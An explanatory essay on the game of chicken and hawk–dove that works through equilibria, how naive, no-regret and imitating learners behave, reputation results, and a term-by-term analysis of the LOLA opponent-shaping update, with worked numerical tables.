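# Surplus capture and crash risk when learning-aware agents play chicken and hawk–dove

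## Chicken, hawk–dove and agents that learn

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Political scientists use it to describe brinkmanship between nuclear powers, economists use it for hard bargaining, and biologists, who call it hawk–dove, use it for animals that compete over food or territory. More recently, machine learning researchers have used it to study software agents that learn by playing against one another.

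Chicken and hawk–dove are interesting mostly when agents take each other's learning into account. Such an agent can stand firm until a simpler opponent learns to yield, and so gain the larger payoff at the opponent's expense. If both agents take this approach, each may wait for the other to yield, and neither does. Both outcomes depend on the structure of the game and on how ordinary learners behave in it.

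### Two drivers

Chicken takes its name from a story about two drivers who speed towards each other down the middle of a road. Each can go straight or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver is the "chicken" and loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to this contest, and Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1966 article "The Game of Chicken" was an early systematic study of it.

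A driver gets T for going straight when the other swerves, R when both swerve, S for swerving when the other goes straight, and P when both go straight. The game is chicken whenever T > R > S > P. The payoffs used from here on come from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021). Each cell gives the row driver's payoff first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
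|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Go straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

So T = 40, R = 30, S = 0 and P = −30.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The driver going straight would drop from 40 to 30 by swerving, and the driver swerving would drop from 0 to −30 by going straight. Mutual swerving is the fairest outcome and has the largest total payoff, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could go from 30 to 40 by going straight.

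There is a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. Suppose that B goes straight with probability q. Swerving gives A an average of R(1 − q) + Sq, and going straight gives T(1 − q) + Pq. These are equal at

q* = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

This is the yielding threshold. A driver does better to swerve if the chance that the other goes straight is above the threshold, and to go straight if it is below. T − R is what a driver gains by going straight against a swerver, and S − P is what a driver gains by swerving to avoid a crash, so a worse crash lowers the threshold. With the numbers above, the threshold is 10/(10 + 30), or 1/4.

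If each driver goes straight with probability 1/4, neither can gain by switching actions, so the pair is in equilibrium. Each driver then gets 30 × 3/4 = 22.5 on average, and they crash in one round out of sixteen. This average payoff is slightly higher than the 20 per driver when one always wins, because both drivers swerve in nine rounds out of sixteen, and mutual swerving pays a total of 60, against 40 for a one-sided win.

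The prisoner's dilemma differs from chicken only in that P is greater than S. Papers that treat the two games together often label swerving "cooperate" and going straight "defect". Hutter's version of the dilemma keeps the payoffs of 40, 30 and 0 but changes −30 to 10. Against an opponent who always defects, a player now gets 10 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so cooperation is never the better reply. In chicken, a player facing an opponent who always goes straight gets −30 by going straight and 0 by swerving. Always going straight therefore gives a self-interested opponent a reason to swerve, whereas always defecting in the dilemma gives them no reason to cooperate.

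### Hawks and doves

Biologists came to the game by asking why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight by harmless rules. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) addressed this question with game theory, replacing the reasoning assumed in the classical theory with natural selection. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five fighting strategies, scoring a win at +60 and a serious injury at −100. "Hawk", which always escalates, averaged 80 against "Mouse", which retreats at the first dangerous move, but −19.5 against another Hawk. Mouse averaged 19.5 against Hawk, more than any of the other four strategies did. Most of that score was a bonus for the time and energy it saved.

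Maynard Smith and Price also noted that if others retreat from a reckless fighter, an animal may benefit from being reckless in a way that others can recognise but not fake. They gave the male elephant in musth as a possible example. Musth is a periodic state of frenzy in which a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face and other elephants keep away.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) contains the two-strategy hawk–dove game that textbooks now use. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk escalates until it wins or is injured, and injury lowers its payoff by C (D in the 1976 article). A dove only displays, and retreats if the other escalates. When two doves meet, each is equally likely to get the prize, so each expects V/2. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured, so each expects (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove,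 the hawk gets V and the dove gets 0.

In the notation used for the drivers, T = V, R = V/2, S = 0 and P = (V − C)/2. The payoffs are ordered as in chicken as long as V is smaller than C. If V is larger, P rises above S and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. T − R is V/2 and S − P is (C − V)/2, which add up to C/2, so the yielding threshold is V/C. This agrees with Maynard Smith and Parker's result that in a stable population of indistinguishable animals, each escalates with probability V/C.

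In this game, the two animals' payoffs add up to V unless they fight, which reduces the total. Two doves share V, and a lone hawk takes it all. The mixed equilibrium therefore looks worse here than it did for the drivers. It gives each animal (V/2)(1 − V/C), less than the V/2 that the two average when one always yields. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, call it inefficient for this reason.

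The drivers' matrix is not a hawk–dove game in this strict sense. Starting from mutual swerving, a driver who switches to going straight gains 10 while the other loses 30, whereas a hawk gains exactly what the dove loses. The chicken matrix in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) does fit. Each player gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets +1. This is equivalent to an injury 100 times as large as the prize, so the yielding threshold is 1/100.

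Maynard Smith and Parker also considered contestants that can tell their roles apart, such as the owner of a territory and an intruder. The mixture is then no longer stable, and two conventions are stable instead: the owner escalates and the intruder retreats, or the reverse. This holds even if the role doesn't make an animal stronger or the prize more valuable to it. Maynard Smith (1989) later remarked in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that it was almost as if animals could toss a coin to decide the winner.

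### Naive learners and shapers

A learning agent has a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and it adjusts the numbers in that rule (its parameters) with experience. A naive learner adjusts them in whatever direction raises its own payoff against the opponent's present policy. If θ_A stands for A's parameters, θ_B for B's, and U_A for A's expected payoff given both, the naive update is

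θ_A ← θ_A + δ · ∂U_A(θ_A, θ_B)/∂θ_A,

where δ is the size of the step. The calculation treats θ_B as a constant, a fixed part of the environment, although B is busy adjusting it.

A shaper chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the opponent learns. It may accept a lower payoff now to move the opponent's next policy in a useful direction. An agent that only forecasts that policy and prepares a good reply is not a shaper, because it doesn't try to change the policy. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced LOLA, a shaping rule that differentiates through the opponent's predicted learning step. They tested LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies (a guessing game of pure conflict) and a grid game about collecting coins, but not in chicken.

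Experiments with such agents involve two easily confused kinds of repetition. In each round of play, both agents act and collect their payoffs, and in each update they change their policies. Foerster and colleagues keep policies fixed through an episode of many rounds and let the agents learn only between episodes. They compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator gathers data from the road and periodically sends out a newly trained policy. In Hutter's main experiments, the agents update after every round.

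An agent with memory can respond to its opponent within an episode. In the repeated games that Foerster and colleagues study, a policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, is one such policy, and it punishes a defector even if the defector never learns. Shaping instead acts on the opponent's learning updates to influence the policy that the opponent will use in the next episode.

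### What two naive learners do

Let p be the probability that A goes straight and q the probability that B does. A's expected payoff rises with p at the rate

(T − R) − q((T − R) + (S − P)),

which is 10 − 40q with the drivers' numbers. B's rises with q at the rate 10 − 40p. So each learner becomes bolder while the other goes straight less than a quarter of the time, and more cautious while the other does so more often than that.

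If the two learners adjust p and q directly, in very small steps, any gap between p and q grows exponentially until one of them reaches a pure strategy. Suppose that A starts at 0.50 and B at 0.45. Both face an opponent above the threshold, so both become more cautious, but B does so faster because its opponent is bolder. When q has dropped to 0.25, p has dropped only to 0.40. From then on A does better by becoming bolder again, while B keeps becoming more cautious, until A always goes straight and B always swerves. Two learners that start with p equal to q converge to the mixed equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance moves them away from it.

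Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analysed this kind of learning for all two-player, two-action games in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*. In chicken, the learners move away from the point where both gradients vanish and end in a corner of the square of possible (p, q) pairs. That corner is always a Nash equilibrium. Two naive learners therefore do not settle on a crash, because a crash is not an equilibrium.

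Hutter reports the same outcome for agents with richer policies, which can also react to a prediction of the opponent's move. One of the two naive learners ends up always going straight and the other always swerving. Their parameters start as small random numbers, and small differences between them determine which agent does which, as the coin toss does for the animals. Before these numbers are drawn, neither agent has an advantage, so each expects (40 + 0)/2 = 20, a third less than the 30 each would get if both swerved. In a hawk–dove game each expects V/2, which is what a dove gets against another dove.

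In Lu and colleagues' experiments, naive learners averaged about 0 against each other. We would expect that average if one learner won and the other lost, but it is weak evidence that this happened, because in that matrix mutual swerving also pays 0 and the mixed equilibrium pays −0.01.

People behaved in much the same way when members of one group played hawk–dove against members of another and everyone was shown the exact payoff of each action. Arigapudi and colleagues describe two laboratory experiments with this setup, by Oprea and colleagues in 2011 and Benndorf and colleagues in 2016, in which one group settled on hawk and the other on dove.

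The exact payoffs may have mattered a good deal. In the model that Arigapudi and colleagues propose, newcomers to each of two populations judge by a sample of past encounters, and if some samples are small, the populations can settle in a mixed state with frequent fights. This can happen even if most members know their opponents' true behaviour and only a small minority relies on small samples, provided that V/C is far enough from 1/2. The model concerns large populations, so it may not carry over to a pair of agents. Hutter also computed the gradients in the matrix games exactly, as did Lu and colleagues, so no sampling error could disturb the split. The clean division into one winner and one loser is less certain for agents that learn from a few noisy rounds.

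## Why an adapting opponent gives way

Two naive learners in chicken split into a winner and a loser, and small initial differences determine which is which. Suppose that A stops adapting and goes straight in every round, while B keeps learning. A is then always above the yielding threshold, so B would earn more by swerving. If B's learning rule moves it towards whatever earns more, B will eventually swerve in nearly every round, and in those rounds A gets T and B gets S.

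The claim about B's learning rule is the less secure part of this argument because it holds for many rules but not all. A also needs enough rounds to recover what it loses in crashes while B is still learning.

### Learning from crashes

With the drivers' payoffs, B's payoff changes with its own probability of going straight, q, at the rate 10 − 40p, where p is A's probability of going straight. If A always goes straight, the rate is −30 for every value of q. A naive learner that adjusts q directly therefore lowers it by the same amount at every update until it reaches zero.

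Fictitious play is an older rule in which a player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the opponent's fixed probabilities, and plays the best reply to them. The count can start with imagined observations, which represent what the player expects before the first round. Suppose B starts with ten imagined observations of A swerving, and A goes straight every time.

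| Round | B's estimate that A goes straight | B's action | A's payoff | A's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0/10 = 0 | straight | −30 | −30 |
| 2 | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 | straight | −30 | −60 |
| 3 | 2/12 ≈ 0.17 | straight | −30 | −90 |
| 4 | 3/13 ≈ 0.23 | straight | −30 | −120 |
| 5 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | swerve | 40 | −80 |
| 6 | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 | swerve | 40 | −40 |
| 7 | 6/16 ≈ 0.38 | swerve | 40 | 0 |
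| 8 | 7/17 ≈ 0.41 | swerve | 40 | 40 |

B yields once its estimate passes 1/4, and keeps yielding because the estimate keeps rising. If A had swerved throughout, B would have kept going straight and A would have got 0 in every round. Instead, A loses 120 in the four crashes, recovers it over the next three rounds at 40 each, and is ahead from the eighth round onwards. In a game of six rounds, A would have done better to swerve.

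More generally, if B starts with k imagined swerves, it yields once the number of crashes exceeds k(T − R)/(S − P). A loses S − P in each crash compared with swerving, so its total loss is about k(T − R), plus any extra from rounding up to a whole number of crashes. The estimate k(T − R) does not depend on the crash payoff P, because a worse crash increases A's loss per crash but reduces the number of crashes needed before B yields.

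But the rounding can matter more than the rest. In the matrix that Lu and colleagues used, where a crash gives each player −100 and the threshold is 1/100, a single crash outweighs ten imagined swerves. A loses 99 more in that crash than it would have by swerving. It then gets 1 per round instead of −1, so it needs 50 rounds to recover the loss.

A cannot teach B to swerve with fewer crashes by mixing in a few swerves of its own, because each one adds to B's count of swerves and so raises the number of crashes B needs. A does not need to know how B learns, as long as B prefers swerving to crashing and B's learning rule responds to that preference. LOLA, by contrast, derives its behaviour from a prediction of B's next learning step.

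### The ceiling and the floor

The Stackelberg payoff is the most a player can get by committing first to a strategy, possibly a random one, when the other player then makes its best reply. Suppose A commits to going straight with probability p. If p is below 1/4, B goes straight and A gets −30p, which is at most 0. If p is above 1/4, B swerves and A gets 40p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 10p. This payoff rises from about 32.5 just above the threshold to 40 when A always goes straight. In any game of chicken, T is greater than R, so the best commitment is to always go straight, and the Stackelberg payoff is T.

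T is also the highest payoff in the table, so A can't average more than 40 per round, however it steers B's learning. Constant play brings A to that average in the long run.

A player's security payoff is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. For B this is S, which is 0 here, because B gets at least S by swerving and can get less with any strategy that sometimes goes straight, since A might go straight as well. B also gets S once it has learned to yield. It could have had this much from the first round by always swerving, without learning anything and without the crashes.

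### The guarantee against no-regret learners

A shaper may not know whether its opponent uses gradient learning, fictitious play or some other rule, but a more general result covers a large family of opponents called no-regret learners. A learner's regret is what it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. A learner is no-regret if, whatever its opponent does, its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round goes to zero.

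Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an "optimizer" playing against a no-regret learner can bring its average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff, given enough rounds. The result holds for any no-regret algorithm, including those that observe only the payoff of the action they took. It assumes two players, finitely many actions and no discounting of later rounds. The learner must also have no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative equals or beats against everything the optimizer could do. Chicken meets this condition because each action is the only best reply to one of the opponent's actions.

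The general proof handles ties by having the optimizer deviate slightly from its Stackelberg strategy, so that the learner strictly prefers the intended reply. Chicken has no such tie, and the argument is short. If A always goes straight, B's best action in hindsight is to swerve. Each crash adds S − P, or 30, to B's regret, and rounds in which B swerves add nothing. The number of crashes is therefore B's total regret divided by 30. If B's regret per round goes to zero, so does the share of rounds that end in a crash.

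A known bound on regret limits the number of crashes. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews a standard rule called exponential weights. The rule gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far, and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. With k actions, payoffs that span a range h, and a learning rate suited to n rounds, its average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). The drivers have two actions and payoffs that span 70, so over 10,000 rounds the bound allows about 388 crashes. That is a worst case over everything A might do. If A always goes straight, the rule gives about 195 expected crashes, and A averages 38.6 per round, crashes included.

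A learner can yield without being a no-regret learner. Hartline points out that fictitious play, called "follow the leader" in its one-player form, has high regret against an opponent who changes actions at just the wrong moments. Any rule that never randomises has this weakness. B still learns to yield here, because an opponent who always goes straight is the easiest to learn about.

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone paired Bully, a strategy that always goes straight in chicken, with two versions of Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn. The payoffs were T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1. Over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds, Bully averaged 3.375 against one version and 3.374 against the other. The learners took a random action one time in ten, and half of those actions were to go straight, so we would expect a crash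 in one round out of twenty. Bully's expected average is then 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, so the learners' random actions account for the whole gap between its score and 3.5.

### Why steering is simple in chicken

In other games, an optimizer can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg payoff by changing its strategy over time. Hartline gives an example in which the learner has three actions, Left, Mid and Right, and favours the one with the best total so far. The optimizer plays Up for the first half of the game, during which the learner settles on Left and Mid accumulates large losses. The optimizer then switches to Down. Mid is now the learner's best reply, but its old losses keep its total below Right's, so the learner drifts to Right, as the optimizer wants. The optimizer averages about 1 per round in a game whose Stackelberg payoff is 0.

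Deng and colleagues proved that in any game where the learner has only two actions, the optimizer can't get more than its Stackelberg payoff per round in the long run. For chicken, this already follows from the table.

Finding a good way to steer a learner can also be very hard, even for an optimizer who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best one. The proof uses games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds, so it does not apply to chicken, where each player has two actions. In chicken, an agent can stumble on the best long-run policy without planning.

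The guarantee depends on there being a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) contains a counterexample with two learners in which the optimizer gets strictly less than its Stackelberg payoff. That payoff assumes that the learners reply to the optimizer with a Nash equilibrium between themselves, which having no regret doesn't ensure.

Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, starts from different assumptions and reaches a similar conclusion about learners. Suppose that B's rule ignores A's payoffs, and that two players who both use such rules always reach a Nash equilibrium if the game has one without randomising. Suppose also that A's payoff for a crash changes from −30 to 10 while B's payoffs stay the same. Going straight is then better for A whatever B does, and the only equilibrium is for A to go straight and B to swerve. B's rule responds to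 A's moves in the same way in this game as in chicken. So if A plays chicken exactly as a learner with the altered payoffs would, B must end up swerving.

Schipper shows that a player can secure at least the Stackelberg payoff in this way, averaged over games, and that this also holds for games in which each player has two actions. He concludes that players have no incentive to adopt such learning rules if they could teach instead, and he cites several laboratory studies in which people teach their opponents.

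### Imitators

Some simple rules don't move towards the better reply. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, analyse a player that copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. They became interested in this rule after an experiment in which people played against computer programs in a two-firm market and, on average, easily beat every program except the imitator.

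In their version of chicken, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and the opponent goes straight. The opponent earns 4 and the imitator earns 1, so the imitator goes straight in the next round. If the opponent goes straight again, they crash and both get 0. The imitator keeps going straight because the opponent did no better. If the opponent swerves, the imitator earns more and again has no reason to change. The imitator therefore never swerves again, and the opponent's total lead can never exceed the 3 points from the first round.

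An opponent that wants a high payoff for itself, rather than a lead over the imitator, does best by always swerving, which gives both players 3 in every round. With the drivers' numbers, going straight would earn 40 once and at most 0 in each later round, while swerving earns 30 every time.

The imitator escapes exploitation because it compares its payoff with its opponent's, whereas the learners above compare theirs with what their other action would have earned. A crash hurts both drivers equally, so it gives the imitator no reason to change its action. This protects only the imitator's payoff relative to its opponent's. If A keeps going straight because it wrongly expects B to adapt, they crash in every round after the first and both average close to −30. A shaper that treats every opponent as a learner would therefore do badly against an imitator unless it noticed that the crashes were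 having no effect.

### Slow learners

A slow learner moves towards the better reply, but the game may end before it gets there. Suppose B, the fictitious player, starts with 10,000 imagined swerves instead of ten. It then yields only after 3,334 crashes, and A needs another 2,501 rounds at 40 to make up the loss. A therefore gains from teaching only if the game lasts more than about 5,800 rounds. If it lasts 1,000, B never yields and A would have done better to swerve throughout.

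A gradient learner can also be slow because of how it represents q. Learning programs often adjust a number that a logistic function converts into q, rather than q itself. The gradient with respect to that number includes the factor q(1 − q), which is close to zero if B is already almost certain to go straight. For small steps, a learner that starts at q = 0.99 takes about eight times as many updates to come down to 0.5 as one that starts at 0.9. It has the same incentive to swerve, but it rarely tries swerving and so gets little signal from it.

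A player who adapts quickly is easy to teach to give way, so learning slowly can be a way of standing firm. Littman and Stone observe that chicken gives players an incentive to act stupid, and that two smart opponents may end up in a second game of chicken over who holds off learning for longer.

The game may also end before a firm player has had time to convince its opponent. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) raises this problem for games in which the players' own actions can end the relationship, such as a currency attack that topples a central bank. Suppose that each crash has an even chance of ending the drivers' game. The chance that the game continues after the four crashes B needs to learn is then one in sixteen. If the first crash is always fatal, as it might be with real cars or nuclear weapons, B can't learn from crashes at all, and this section's argument doesn't apply.

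### Opponents with a reputation to protect

An opponent may also reason about A instead of adjusting by trial and error. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) studies one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but knows everything that happened before. The opponents think there is some chance, possibly tiny, that the long-lived player is of a type that always plays its Stackelberg strategy. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is close to its Stackelberg payoff or higher.

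Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that is easy to follow in chicken. An opponent goes straight only if it thinks that A will do so with probability 1/4 or less. If A then goes straight, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that A is the committed type by at least four. If this probability starts at 0.01, it can rise to 0.04, then 0.16, then 0.64, but a fourth such rise would take it above 1, which is impossible. So if A keeps going straight, at most three opponents will go straight, and the rest will swerve.

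Those opponents play only once, so they have nothing to gain from looking tough. A long-lived B may refuse to swerve even if it is sure that A will go straight this round. One possible reason, as Wolitzky explains, is that B might suspect that A will later punish it for giving way. In chicken this fear has no basis, because A already holds B down to its security payoff by going straight and has nothing worse to threaten. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, proved that in games with this feature a player can still secure its commitment payoff, which in chicken is T, against a long-lived opponent if the player is sufficiently more patient than the opponent and the opponent believes that the player might be the committed type.

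B may also hope that A will yield. Four crashes leave B 120 worse off than swerving would, and three rounds at 40 would make up that loss if A then gave way. The same calculation made teaching worthwhile for A. Schmidt notes that if both sides want to commit in this way, they can't both get their preferred outcome, and that reputation benefits whichever side is sufficiently more patient or more likely to be truly committed. If A and B are alike in both respects, B has no more reason to yield than A does.

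## The LOLA update in chicken, term by term

LOLA tends to go straight in chicken because it calculates how its policy will affect the opponent's next learning step. The game is simple enough that we can write out the whole calculation.

Suppose that each player's policy is a single number, with no memory of earlier rounds. A goes straight with probability x and B with probability y. Let

D = (T − R) + (S − P),

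which is the denominator of the yielding threshold and equals 40 with the drivers' payoffs.

### Three parts

If B is a naive learner that takes steps of size η, its next step changes y by

Δy = η((T − R) − xD).

A naive learner in A's position would try to raise U_A(x, y). LOLA tries to raise U_A(x, y + Δy), its payoff against the policy that B is about to have. The first-order version replaces this with a linear approximation, U_A(x, y) + Δy · ∂U_A/∂y. In chicken,

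∂U_A/∂y = −((R − S) + xD).

Differentiating the approximation with respect to x gives three terms, because x affects A's payoff directly, affects how much B's move matters to A, and affects Δy. The first term is the naive gradient. Hutter calls the second "anticipate" and the third "shape".

| Part | Formula | With the drivers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | (T − R) − yD | 10 − 40y |
| Shaping | ηD((R − S) + xD) | η(1200 + 1600x) |
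| Anticipation | ηD(xD − (T − R)) | η(1600x − 400) |

A positive total makes A go straight more often, and a negative total makes it swerve more often.

The naive part is A's ordinary incentive to go straight rather than swerve, given B's current probability of going straight. It is negative whenever that probability is above the threshold.

The shaping part is the product of two effects. If A goes straight more often, B's next step shifts towards swerving by ηD for each unit of x. A then gains (R − S) + xD for each unit by which B goes straight less. This gain is a weighted average of R − S, which A gains from B's swerving if A swerves too, and T − P, which A gains if it goes straight. With the drivers' numbers, it lies between 30 and 70. In chicken T > R, S > P and R > S, so D and R − S are both positive. The shaping part is therefore positive for every x and y, and it pushes A towards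 going straight even if B is certain to go straight as well.

The anticipation part adjusts A's update for B's predicted step, treating that step as fixed. If x is above the threshold of 1/4, B will become more cautious, which makes going straight more attractive to A. If x is below the threshold, B will become bolder, and the anticipation part pushes A towards swerving. The two corrections add up to ηD(2xD + 2R − T − S), which can't be negative if two swerving drivers get at least as much in total as a winner and a loser. This is true of the drivers' game and of hawk–dove, so in those games the corrections together never favour swerving.

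In the prisoner's dilemma with Hutter's payoffs, T − R is 10 and S − P is −10, so D is zero and both corrections vanish. A LOLA agent whose policy was a single number would therefore learn to defect, just as a naive learner does. LOLA can shape its opponent in that game only if policies respond to the other player's moves, whereas in chicken a policy that is just the probability of going straight is enough.

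The original LOLA rule contains only the naive and shaping parts. Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation part to focus on shaping, and left the effect of anticipation for later work. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored it, and Hutter's experiments include it too. The naive and anticipation parts without the shaping part form a rule that Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010 and Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead. LookAhead is not a shaper because it only prepares for the opponent's next policy.

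### At the point of a crash

Suppose both players always go straight, so x = y = 1. The naive part is −30, since A would gain 30 by swerving. The shaping part is +2800η and the anticipation part is +1200η. The total is −30 + 4000η, which is positive if η is larger than 0.0075. At η = 0.0075, A predicts that B's chance of going straight will fall from 1 to 0.775 in the next step. So under LOLA, A can prefer to stay on course even if it expects B to give way by only a bit more than a fifth, because B would give way less if A softened.

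The original rule, without anticipation, needs a rate above about 0.011. LookAhead needs a rate above 0.025. Above that rate, B's predicted chance of going straight falls below the threshold, so going straight becomes the better reply. A large enough η can therefore make even an agent that isn't trying to shape its opponent drive on towards a crash, because it expects the other to have shifted towards swerving by then.

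The naive part is lowest when B always goes straight (y = 1), and the corrections are smallest when A always swerves (x = 0). The total is therefore lowest at this pair of policies, where it equals −30 + 800η. This is positive when the rate η is above 0.0375, so above that rate first-order LOLA pushes towards going straight from every pair of policies.

### Policies stored as log-odds

Programs usually store a policy as log-odds, the logarithm of x/(1 − x), which can be any real number and always convert back to a valid probability. Hutter's agents use log-odds, as do those in *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022), a study of shapers that predict each other consistently.

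Every part of A's gradient is then multiplied by x(1 − x), as in the previous section. That factor changes only A's speed, not its direction, so we can divide it out. The two corrections are also multiplied by [y(1 − y)]². When B is nearly certain, its own gradient is smaller, so A predicts a smaller step, and a given step in log-odds also changes y by less. Each effect contributes one factor of y(1 − y). The formulas are otherwise unchanged, with η[y(1 − y)]² replacing η as the look-ahead rate.

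The table shows the result for η = 1 when both players go straight with the same probability. The last column is for exact LOLA.

| x and y | Naive | Shaping | Anticipation | First-order total | Exact total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | +56.3 | 0 | +56.3 | +56.3 |
| 0.50 | −10 | +125 | +25 | +140 | +42 |
| 0.90 | −26 | +21.4 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +50.5 |
| 0.99 | −29.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −29.2 | −29.1 |

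Programs typically start near the second row, with log-odds close to zero, so each policy is close to a coin flip. From there, a naive learner moves towards swerving (−10), while a LOLA agent moves much faster towards going straight (+140). This agrees with Lu and colleagues' chicken experiments, in which a single update against most random policies made LOLA go straight with high probability.

At the mixed equilibrium, shown in the first row, a naive learner doesn't change its policy, but LOLA still pushes towards going straight. Letcher and colleagues proved that LOLA can in general leave an equilibrium this way, because the shaping part can be nonzero where the naive part is zero.

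In the last row the corrections have almost disappeared. LOLA predicts that an opponent that goes straight 99% of the time will take a tiny step whatever A does, so holding out seems to achieve nothing and the naive term outweighs the corrections. With η = 1, the first-order push changes direction when both players go straight about 91% of the time. Raising η to 100 moves that point only to about 99.1%, because the corrections shrink with the square of B's chance of swerving. LOLA is therefore pushed toward swerving most readily against a learner that starts out very bold, which is the slow learner of the previous section.

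The first-order total depends on whether policies are written as probabilities or log-odds, although the choice shouldn't matter to a sensible agent because both describe the same driving behavior. At x = y = 0.95 and η = 1, the total is about +3812 in probabilities and −19 in log-odds. Part of the gap arises because the same step size η produces a larger step when the policy is written in probabilities. No fixed rescaling of η removes the gap, because the conversion factor [y(1 − y)]² changes as B learns.

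Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that LOLA's sensitivity to how policies are parameterised is a general defect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they applied an invertible change of coordinates that left every policy available, and LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. They also took two neural networks with the same architecture and behaviour but different weights, and a single LOLA update made them behave very differently. Their alternative, POLA, penalises the distance between old and new policies rather than between old and new parameters, so the ideal form of its update does not depend on the parameterisation.

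### Exact LOLA

First-order LOLA uses a linear approximation around B's current policy to estimate the effect of B's predicted step. At a coin flip with η = 1, that step is −2.5 in log-odds. The slope of y at that point is 1/4, so the approximation lowers y by 0.625, from 0.5 to −0.125. A is then responding to an impossible policy in which B swerves with probability 1.125.

Exact LOLA first works out where the step would take B and evaluates everything there. Write y′ for B's predicted new probability of going straight. With log-odds, and with x(1 − x) divided out as before, the exact gradient is

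(T − R) − y′D + ηD · y(1 − y) · y′(1 − y′) · ((R − S) + xD).

The first two terms are the naive part evaluated at B's new policy, so they already include the effect of anticipating B's update, and the last term is the shaping part. In the coin-flip case, y′ is about 0.076 and the total is +42, less than a third of the first-order figure.

Exact LOLA sometimes gives a larger update than first-order LOLA. At x = y = 0.9, its total is +50.5, compared with +3.8. B's predicted step takes it from 0.9 to 0.46, where its behaviour is much more sensitive to small changes in log-odds. First-order LOLA doesn't account for this because it uses the slope at 0.9.

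The larger difference appears as η grows. The first-order corrections are proportional to η, so they grow without limit, but in the exact version B's concession can't exceed a full swerve. Once A predicts that B will almost certainly swerve, y′(1 − y′) is close to zero and A has no more shaping to do. With η = 30, the coin-flip total is +4490 for first-order LOLA and +10 for exact LOLA, the amount A gains by going straight against a swerver.

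The exact and first-order updates can also point in opposite directions. Suppose A goes straight 10% of the time, B goes straight half the time, and η is again 30. A is below the threshold, so a naive B would become bolder, and exact LOLA predicts that B's probability of going straight will rise to almost 1. The exact update therefore pushes A towards swerving (−30), while the first-order update pushes A towards going straight (+2090). The linear approximation still gives A an enormous influence on B's step, although that step will take B to a point where A's influence is negligible.

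Willi and colleagues found that chicken was the only game they tried in which exact and first-order LOLA learned to behave differently, and the LOLA agents they saw crash into each other were first-order. Hutter also found that switching to the first-order formula drastically changed the outcomes in chicken at high look-ahead rates. If policies are stored as probabilities, the two versions agree exactly as long as the predicted y stays between 0 and 1, because A's payoff is then linear in y.

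The terms are easy to confuse because Foerster and colleagues use "LOLA-Ex" for agents that compute derivatives without sampling error but still apply the first-order formula.

### What LOLA takes for granted

To predict B's step, A needs to know B's payoffs and B's policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the second requirement by having each agent estimate the other's parameters from its recent moves. In the coin-collecting game, LOLA agents cooperated, by picking up coins of their own colour, about 80% of the time when they had the true parameters and about 60% when they had to estimate them. Zhao and colleagues argue that the LOLA update is not well defined when A sees only B's behaviour, because many sets of parameters fit the same behaviour but lead to different updates. In chicken with one-number policies, A can easily estimate y but still has to guess whether B adjusts a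 probability or its log-odds.

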